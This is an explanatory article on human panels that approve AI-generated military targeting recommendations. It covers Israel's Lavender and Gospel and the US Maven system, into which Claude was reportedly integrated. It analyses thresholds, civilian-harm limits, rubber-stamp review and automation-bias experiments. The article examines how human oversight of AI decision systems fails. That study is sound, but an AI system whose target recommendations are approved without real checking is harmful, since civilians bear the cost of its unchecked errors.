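# Human panels that approve machine recommendations to kill: how review fails and who is responsible

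## What it means for a panel to approve a machine's recommendation

Armed forces, hospitals and police forces use software that proposes which people or places to strike, which patients to treat first or which victims to protect first. Each proposal is a *recommendation*, which people may accept or reject. Often it takes effect only after a person approves it, an arrangement known as having a *human in the loop*. The people whose approval it needs are a *panel*, whether they vote, advise one commander or sign one after another.

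Governments cite a panel's approval when critics ask whether machines now decide who dies. How well the approval answers those critics depends on what the panel members did before giving it, and a signature or a show of hands is poor evidence of what they did.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A *decision-support system* is software that informs or proposes a decision but does not carry it out. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says such software can describe, by flagging the relevant items in a large body of information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommend, by nominating a target or proposing a course of action. One system may do any or all of these, and none of them strictly requires artificial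 intelligence (rule-based "expert systems" are an older way to do the same job). Newer statistical methods can combine far more data from more sources, which explains the current interest in systems such as Maven, which the US military uses to put possible targets before commanders, and those that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself. It compares what its sensors pick up with a stored target profile and attacks when the two match, "without anyone having to approve the strike" (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some old and simple devices meet this description, and landmines are sometimes counted among them.

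An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore argue that the safety of an autonomous weapon depends mostly on limits that people set beforehand on target types, area and duration, and on some means of stopping the weapon once it is running. For a decision-support system, they focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output, which is what a panel is supposed to do.

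The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can blur. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator must order each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target independently of the operator. A setting therefore determines which kind of system the same hardware is. The user's behaviour can also blur the line. *Automation bias* is the habit of following machine advice more than its accuracy warrants, even against other evidence, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn the user into a "passive approver". A decision-support system used this way behaves much like an autonomous weapon with a short delay.

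Rules for autonomous weapons may not cover a machine whose recommendations a panel must approve, because of how such weapons are defined. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the Pentagon's definition: a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In 2026 a group of UN experts agreed a similar definition for lethal systems, which also depends on the absence of intervention by a human operator. A system that needs a person's approval for every target therefore seems to fall outside both definitions, however little that person does before approving.

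The Pentagon's definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. These weapons attack unless the supervisor stops them, whereas a system with a human in the loop attacks only if the human approves. This difference in design has no practical effect if the approver always approves.

The talks on new rules follow the same boundary, covering autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two more years on an international instrument for autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists decision-support systems among the military uses of AI and holds that the law of war applies to all of those uses. But these systems have no dedicated set of rules, for example on how closely an approver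 must check a recommendation.

The public also seems to care a good deal about the approval step. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, including lethal decision support, lethal force with a human in the loop and fully autonomous lethal force. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Governments therefore have a political reason to keep a person in the loop even if that person catches no mistakes.

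### Three forms of panel

On some panels, members have equal votes. Some hospital committees work this way when they decide who joins the waiting list for an organ, or who gets an intensive-care bed when there are too few. Physicians, nurses and perhaps a social worker or an ethicist discuss the case and vote, and the count decides the outcome.

A staff cell is different, because only one person decides. Intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and a lawyer give a commander their views, and the commander gives or withholds the order. The commander can go against their advice even when it is unanimous.

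The third arrangement is a chain of sign-offs, in which each person clears the target and passes the file to the next. Anyone in the chain may be able to remove the target, but the members don't have to meet, and later members see a file that others have already cleared.

Armed forces use the staff cell and the chain of sign-offs, usually together. They rarely hold a formal vote on a strike, because a commander decides and everyone else advises or gives clearance.

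Accounts of how the United States selects targets show the combination. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, asked former military officials how a fixed site in Iran would have come to be attacked. Analysts gather intelligence and study satellite images, often years ahead. The site goes on a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains and that military lawyers scrutinise. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the target again, and if they notice an anomaly they can send it for a closer comparison of images by computer. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds two points about doctrine. Commanders decide whether to strike, and "target vetting", the step that checks whether the underlying intelligence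 is accurate, is optional. (A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is optional all the same.)

Anyone who judges a military approval afterwards must first work out who was on the panel. Its members may have done their parts years apart, and some may not have known they were approving a strike.

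### Review and ratification

One question separates a panel that reviews from a panel that does not. Could this panel have said no, on grounds it checked itself?

A panel *reviews* a machine's recommendation when its members are able to reject it and have their own grounds for judging it. To be able to reject it, they need the authority to do so, enough time to use that authority, and a procedure in which their rejection stops the strike. To have their own grounds, they need evidence that does not come from the recommendation. If a panel lacks either of these and approves the recommendation anyway, it *ratifies*, or rubber-stamps, the recommendation, because there was no independent check that could have led to its rejection.

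A panel that spends an hour seriously studying the system's summary of a target and then approves the strike has only ratified the recommendation, because the summary is part of what needed checking. A panel that spends ten minutes on a fresh image from another source, and would have sent the target back if the image had shown a playground, has reviewed the recommendation, whether or not ten minutes was enough. A panel that examines everything carefully but whose objections are filed while the strike goes ahead has also only ratified it, though this may seem unfair to its members.

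Jungherr and colleagues similarly write that being formally "in the loop" is not enough. They say the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and be held responsible for the outcome. This standard covers the whole time a system operates. The question about saying no is narrower, so it is easier to ask a particular panel about a specific approval.

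Lawmakers asked something close to it after an American missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. As Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports, they wanted to know: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" This gets at the grounds. It leaves out whether a bad result would have stopped the strike, and a full inquiry would have to ask that as well. (Whether AI had any part in the error was unclear that spring, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts.)

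A panel's voting record alone does not show whether it reviews recommendations carefully. If a hundred recommendations are all correct, a careful panel approves all of them, and so does a panel that reads none. Rejections are also limited evidence, because two panels can have the same *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that a panel rejects, but very different *catch rates*, the share of wrong recommendations that it rejects. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two panels each reject 10. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent. If one panel rejects exactly the wrong ones, its catch rate is 100 per cent. If the other picks its 10 at random, it will on average reject one wrong recommendation, a catch rate of 10 per cent, and nine correct ones. Rejecting machine advice that should have been followed is called *algorithm aversion*, and when the recommendation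 concerns a patient, it can lead to a death just as a wrongful approval can.

The catch rate matters most, but it is hard to measure because, outside an exercise, nobody knows beforehand which recommendations are wrong.

### The running case

The following case is invented. Real strikes rarely involve a formal vote, but this one does so that there is a count of who agreed.

A decision-support system recommends a strike, which needs the approval of a five-member panel. The members consider the recommendation and vote 5 to 0 in favour. The strike goes ahead, and the target proves to be civilian. An investigator later asks each member separately why they voted yes. Each answers that the system had recommended the strike and that the other four agreed.

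### Two positions on human approval

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions decision-support systems and lists "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the commission's concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

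In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions involving AI. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," one of them said. The witnesses were advocates and scholars making an argument, and none represented the Pentagon.

That spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes an official who went further, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

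There are two positions to test against the evidence. One is that human approval keeps responsibility with people. The other is that approval can make people appear to be in control when they are not.

The Pentagon's official and the witnesses could both be right, because the official was talking about who answers for a strike and the witnesses about how much weight the approval deserves. An officer can be answerable for a strike without having examined it. The ICRC connects these questions in a submission to the United Nations. It accepts that commanders may use decision-support systems, and thinks that good ones may even reduce harm to civilians. But it also holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those determinations. On this view, a panel that only ratifies a machine's recommendation has not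 obviously made the determination required of it.

The real disagreement is about cases in which the approver had no way of finding the mistake. If it is unfair to blame that person or anyone else, the death falls into what philosophers and lawyers call a *responsibility gap*, a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Approval would then have failed to do what the Pentagon claims it does. A defender of the Pentagon's position can reasonably reply that commanders who know they will answer for a strike have every reason to check it first, but that reason is of little use without the means to check. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, has said that the system built at Central Command could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports.

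## What is decided before the panel sees a recommendation

A recommendation to strike comes at the end of a long process. Someone chooses which data to collect. Software detects objects or scores people, and someone sets the score above which it flags a person as a possible target. The software or its users then rank the flagged targets, match them to weapons, estimate how many civilians each strike would kill, and show a reviewer some of this information. A panel that meets only at the end has to work with these choices and may not know what they were.

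Most of the evidence comes from two wars. In Gaza, Israel has used the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets, and Lavender, which deals with people. The United States has used Maven in its 2026 war against Iran. Much of what outsiders know about the Israeli systems comes from soldiers and officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects a good deal of it.

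### Data and scores

The Israeli directorate that uses the Gospel gathers drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources and records of how people move, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Intelligence units choose these sources, usually long before anyone reviews a target. A panel can't change the choice during a meeting, but it can ask how old each source is if the file gives dates.

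Old data are hard to notice when they carry no date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) found what looked like operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but they resembled what journalists had described in a system for monitoring the evacuation. A commander who saw only an estimate of how many people remained in a block could not have known how old the underlying population figure was.

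Software can also introduce its own mistakes. Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems for *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. The investigation reported that an internal audit had found that some of the military's Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. Using internal documents and interviews, the Associated Press also found that faulty data and flawed algorithms can cause the systems to make mistakes, according to Fortune (2025).

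Lavender reportedly scores people by how closely they resemble suspected militants. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used *positive-unlabelled learning*. Its developers start with people whom the military already believes to be militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm looks for features that these people share, then scores others by how closely their data match. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Woodcock says that everyone in Gaza receives a score from 1 to 100.

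Features that raise a person's score reportedly include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. Both can be innocent. Changing phones or addresses is also much less informative during war, because people who flee their homes change addresses and may change phones too, so behavior that was unusual in peacetime can become common among displaced people.

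The choice of training examples matters even more, because if the "known militants" include people who merely belong to a banned organisation, the software will look for more people like them. Human Rights Watch warns of this danger but gives no evidence that it happened with Lavender. The system's developers decide who counts as a militant, and a panel cannot change that definition by reviewing targets one at a time. Its members can ask which definition the developers used and which features raised a particular person's score.

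The Israeli military describes Lavender differently. IDF (2024), its public explanation, last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The military says Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for making that person a target.

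### The threshold

A score leads to a recommendation only if it passes a threshold. Israeli officers reportedly set the threshold for Lavender. An invented example shows how much depends on where the threshold is set.

Suppose 2,000 people in a population of 100,000 are combatants. The share of combatants, called the *base rate*, is then 2 per cent. If a system flags 80 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the 98,000 civilians, it flags 1,600 combatants and 980 civilians. Civilians therefore make up 38 per cent of the 2,580 people flagged.

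Now suppose an officer raises the threshold, so that the system finds only 60 per cent of the combatants but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 1,200 combatants and 98 civilians, so about 8 per cent of its flags are wrong.

| Setting | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, 2,000 combatants | 1,600 | 980 | 400 | 38% |
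| Higher threshold, 2,000 combatants | 1,200 | 98 | 800 | 8% |
| Lower threshold, 200 combatants | 160 | 998 | 40 | 86% |

The last row applies the first system to another population of 100,000, in which only 200 people are combatants. Most of its flags are now wrong. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of combatants that the system finds and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When combatants are rare, even a very small *f* produces many wrong flags because it applies to so many civilians.

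Whichever threshold is chosen, that choice is likely to affect the outcome more than any later vote. A careful panel could in principle make up for the lower threshold, but it would have to review 2,580 files and catch 90 per cent of the civilians among them to reduce their number from 980 to 98. The higher threshold removes as many civilians before anyone opens a file. It also misses 400 more combatants, a military disadvantage that may lead a commander under pressure to prefer the lower threshold.

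In the running case, all five members gave the system's recommendation as a reason for voting yes. With the numbers above and no other evidence, a person the system recommended killing would be a combatant 92 times in 100 at the higher threshold and 62 times in 100 at the lower one. The members could not have told from the recommendation which threshold had been used.

Sylvia (2025) argues that even a good system could produce a whole campaign that is in effect indiscriminate if the threshold for identifying targets is low.

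The best-known figures about Lavender come from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Abraham's sources were six intelligence officers. According to the summary of their account in Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* (2026), Lavender marked about 37,000 people as possible targets in the first weeks of the war, and the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If both figures are right, and the 10 per cent refers to the people marked, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly.

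The 10 per cent might instead be the share of combatants, and of civilians, that the system misclassifies. In the invented population, such a system would flag 1,800 combatants and 9,800 civilians. Someone could truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate, yet 84 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A panel that hears an accuracy figure therefore needs to know what the testers counted.

It also needs to know which threshold they tested. Rehak says in the interview that officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they had hit all the initial targets and still had aircraft available. If so, an error rate measured at an earlier, stricter threshold would be too low for those days. Rehak and Woodcock base their account on press reports that rely on anonymous sources, and, as Sylvia noted in 2025, the Israeli military had not let outsiders examine its systems. The claim is plausible because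 a threshold is easy to change, but it is unconfirmed.

### Ranking, timing and weapons

Developers or targeting staff choose the rules for ranking a long list of targets, and a busy panel may never see what those rules put near the bottom. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a "triage trap", because the software determines which options a commander sees. A panel could vote conscientiously on every file it receives and not know that the system had ranked a less harmful option too low to reach it.

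The ranking may also leave out things that matter to the decision. A hypothetical example in the commentary is an enemy commander whom a state could lawfully kill but who is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. If the ranking reflects only military value, someone on the panel still has to ask whether the strike would be wise.

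The timing of a strike and the weapon used affect who else dies. A third Israeli tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracks the phones of people the military has marked as targets and notifies operators when a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm further technical details. Such an alert can make the home the default place to attack before anyone has compared it with other places.

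Israeli officers also told journalists that the evacuation data helped them decide which types of weapon to use in an area. An undercount of the population can therefore lead to the use of a larger bomb. Planners usually choose the weapon and the time of the strike, but a panel can ask for a smaller weapon or another time of day more easily than it can change a score.

### The estimate of civilian deaths

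One soldier, whose unit was ordered to use software to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, described to Dwoskin a simple method of estimating civilian harm. According to the NZ Herald, analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb it.

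Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and an estimated 2,000 remain, based on phone data. Every building there gets a green light because the district is at 20 per cent of its normal population. For a block of flats with 40 residents, the formula gives an estimate of 8 people inside, but that applies the district's average to one building, and all 40 may have stayed. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off or had no power. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, so the errors would tend to make buildings look emptier than they were. A commander who saw only the green light would not know any of this. The soldier thought that phoning residents would have been more accurate, though much slower.

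The Israeli military says it bases its estimates on all reasonably available information and makes a separate assessment for each strike. It also told Dwoskin that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage.

Someone must also decide how many expected deaths are acceptable. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the military permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant Lavender marked. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, gave a figure of about 15. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the limit for planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October 2023 and fell to 10 on 5 November. According to Diario TI's summary of that reporting, nearly all such strikes needed special approval by late January 2024. Three separate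 inquiries arrived at similar numbers, so the evidence for these limits is better than for most claims about Lavender, although the inquiries' sources may overlap.

A higher figure has much less support. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, one of 24 anonymous soldiers and officers describes a strike for which the military approved 500 deaths to kill one person. The military calls this completely false, according to *İsrailli askerler belgeselde Gazze'yi anlattı!* (2026).

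Rehak multiplies the limits by the number of targets and concludes that the system was set to cause at least 1,500 deaths for every 100 targets. This calculation treats each limit as the number of people killed, but many strikes may have killed fewer, and others may have killed more because the estimate was wrong.

Defenders of the Israeli military reject the idea that estimating deaths is sinister. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (2026) points out that Western armed forces routinely make such estimates and that the law of war requires them to assess foreseeable harm. It cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve officer who helped develop the Israeli procedure, as saying that the procedure was meant to reduce casualties, for example by changing the weapon, warning residents or cancelling the strike. An estimate can reduce casualties, but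 whether it does depends on the limit officers compare it with. A panel that receives the estimate but has no say over the limit controls only part of the safeguard.

### What reviewers in Gaza saw and did

The people who build the software and write the reports choose what reviewers see. Intelligence analysts in Gaza could click through to the information behind a prediction, according to the NZ Herald, but senior commanders received reports with no indication of whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," said a former senior official, who doubted that the person who prepared the report always knew the difference. Commanders who relied on these reports therefore could not treat machine findings with more suspicion.

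Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an attack that draws on technology already in use, shows how a screen can make checking difficult even for an analyst. A man scores 7, which is exactly the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated posts she has no time to verify. She skips part of the file and confirms the score.

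The Israeli procedure, as the IDF describes it, meets the test for review. The IDF says that an analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion from the Gospel, and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals. SpaceWar reports that Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, likewise said every intelligence target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander. The military says it is "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously.

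Anonymous officers describe much less checking. One of Abraham's sources said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. In the passage Longreads (2024) quotes, Abraham adds that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

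Dwoskin's investigation gives a more mixed picture. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, and about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Two people told her that when the war began, the military required only one piece of human-derived intelligence to check a Lavender prediction, down from two. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. That person accepted the reduction to one piece of intelligence, "because it's war", but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

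*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites Dwoskin in calling the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Her findings only partly support this. A three-minute minimum contradicts the claim that every review took 20 seconds, but checking only the target's sex could easily take 20 seconds. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week. The paper also says that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. If so, even reviewers who took their time would have been working through a list whose error rate someone else had chosen.

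Critics have a reasonable complaint about the anonymous testimony in the film *NAZA*. Shlomi Ben-Meir of CAMERA, an organisation that disputes the film's claims, says nobody can match the sources to particular orders or strikes. The Jewish Chronicle adds that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who assess targets but do not make the final decision. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses also included people involved in final authorisation. Settling the matter would require records of individual approvals. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the military had used the tools the group examined.

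The pace is easier to confirm, because Israeli officials have boasted of it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) concluded that Israel's use of these tools had been more about speed than accuracy. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The approval procedure alone falls well short of proving his charge, but an investigator who examined the approvals one by one could miss a threshold or a limit on civilian deaths that applied to all of them.

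### Maven and Claude in the war against Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. More of the evidence about it comes from named officials. In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for leaders to consider. Lyngaas reports that Stanley said the whole department used Maven, and that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Kurilla also gave his figure of more than a thousand targets a day on the record, and said his successor was using the same system against Iran.

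*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters as reporting that in March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, and that Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that Maven nominated the target, or only that it displayed information about a target chosen years earlier.

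In an earlier comparison, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Some of the people no longer needed would have been moving data from one system to another, as Stanley described, and may have noticed mistakes while they did it. The figures don't show how much checking disappeared along with the clerical work.

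Evidence for the role of Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, is weaker. Unnamed sources told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The Washington Post reported, as the opinion piece relays it, that Maven and Claude had suggested coordinates and ranked targets. None of the officials whom Lyngaas quotes by name describes what Claude did. Two major news organisations reported similar roles, so Claude probably did have some part in targeting, but it is unclear how often reviewers relied on its ranking or whether they could see the evidence behind it. (Anthropic later fell into a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its technology, and Palantir faced the task of removing Claude from Maven.)

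In their statements, the officials describe speed and scale but do not say what threshold Maven used, how many of its flags were wrong or how many recommendations reviewers rejected.

American policy leaves these settings largely to commanders. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify what is appropriate. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development, the choice of weapon or recommendations to engage, which would at least bring the earlier steps under a written policy.

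### What a panel should approve and what it should see

Whoever sets up a panel should let it approve the settings that affect every recommendation before it considers any single one. First, engineers should present several thresholds in a table like the one above, with numbers for the population in which the system will operate, and the panel should choose one. The panel should also approve the definition of a legitimate target that the developers used, the minimum evidence required from outside the system, the limit on civilian deaths and the method of estimating them.

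Any change to these settings should go back to the panel. Otherwise an officer could lower the threshold, as Rehak says happened in Gaza, and the panel would go on voting as if nothing had changed. Armed forces will object that they can't wait for a panel to meet, and sometimes this is true. A commander could be allowed to change a setting for a fixed period in an emergency, provided that every file approved under the new setting records it. Many military panels will have no authority over a commander's settings. Those panels should receive the settings in writing, so that members know what error rate they are working with.

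For each recommendation, the screen should give the date of every source and say whether a person or an algorithm produced each finding. Lyngaas similarly argues, about the Iran war, that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from. Panel members should also be able to open the original image or message. A harm estimate should include its method and a range, because a green light looks the same whether a building is empty or a quarter full.

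A resemblance score of 85 out of 100 does not necessarily mean there is an 85 per cent chance that the person is a combatant, though panel members may read it that way. The useful figure is the share of people with past scores of about 85 who proved to be combatants when analysts investigated them independently. If nobody has checked this, the screen should display that fact instead of a percentage.

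Contrary evidence is most likely to be missing. A system that scores people by their resemblance to militants collects reasons for suspicion, and it may have no way to record that a man changed his address because a bomb destroyed his house. Someone has to look for such facts separately. The War on the Rocks commentary proposes using AI as a "red team" to continuously test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This might find objections that tired reviewers would miss. But if the second system uses the same outdated census and faulty translations as the first, it will probably repeat the first one's mistakes, so it needs at least one source that the first did not use. A file with no dates, or with no record that anyone looked for contrary evidence, should go back to the analysts before the panel votes.

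## How much time and information each reviewer needs

A file that shows its dates, sources and contrary evidence helps only if someone reads it and is prepared to act on it. Psychologists have mostly studied people who work alone with a machine's advice, but their results also matter for panels, because a panel can only pool what its members have noticed.

### Errors of commission and omission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments she ran with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two mistakes that people make with an automated aid. An *error of commission* is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information. An *error of omission* is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. A panel makes an error of commission when it approves a strike on a family home that the software has labelled a command post. It makes an error of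 omission when it misses a clinic next to a real command post because the software gave no warning.

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students spent just over an hour on simulated flights. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

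Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65 per cent, although the same screen showed the correct reading. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without the aid, because the aid was right most of the time.

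An armed force that measured only the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped. It would miss that the students had become much worse at the events where the aid failed, which are the reason for having a human approver.

### Why a mostly accurate system is hard to check

The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time, so blind faith does not explain these results. Those who expected more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but knowing that a system is fallible in general gives a person no reason to doubt any particular instruction.

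More accurate systems can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Part of the reason must be that errors become rare. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reviewer who sees 60 files in a shift will see six wrong recommendations on average. If it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the reviewer will see one about every 17 shifts, after roughly a thousand correct recommendations that look much like it.

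Reviewers also learn from experience to distrust their own doubts. A good reviewer might doubt 90 per cent of wrong recommendations and only 10 per cent of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, this reviewer doubts 90 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, so half of the doubts are justified. If the developers improve the system until only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer doubts 9 wrong ones and 99 correct ones, so only one doubt in 12 is justified. After some weeks of raising objections that mostly prove mistaken, many people would raise fewer.

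Such a doubt should hold up the strike until someone has checked it, because a wrongful strike does far more harm than a second look. This is so even though reviewers would be right more often if they ignored these doubts and followed the improved system. A reviewer whose doubt proves mistaken has still done the job properly.

Reviewers can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A panel that trained its members simply to resist the machine would make more errors of this kind.

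### Friend or enemy

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each cadet classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets gave an answer, usually saw advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

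The comparison group came from an earlier survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little tend to be overconfident. To match the cadets, the later study used only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

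On the five easier aircraft, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public sample in 9.0 per cent. Both figures understate how often wrong advice led people to switch, because the denominators (516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public) appear to count every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

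A cadet who had already given the same wrong answer as the AI had nothing to switch and was not counted as biased, so the 8.3 per cent rate does not mean that cadets caught 91.7 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The cadets had classified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in untimed practice. If they did as well when timed, about 23 per cent of the wrong recommendations matched the answer the cadet had already given.

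The public sample scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, so it was reasonable for many of these people to take advice. The cadets still did better in the comparison that adjusts for practice scores, which suggests that their advantage does not come only from being better at recognising aircraft.

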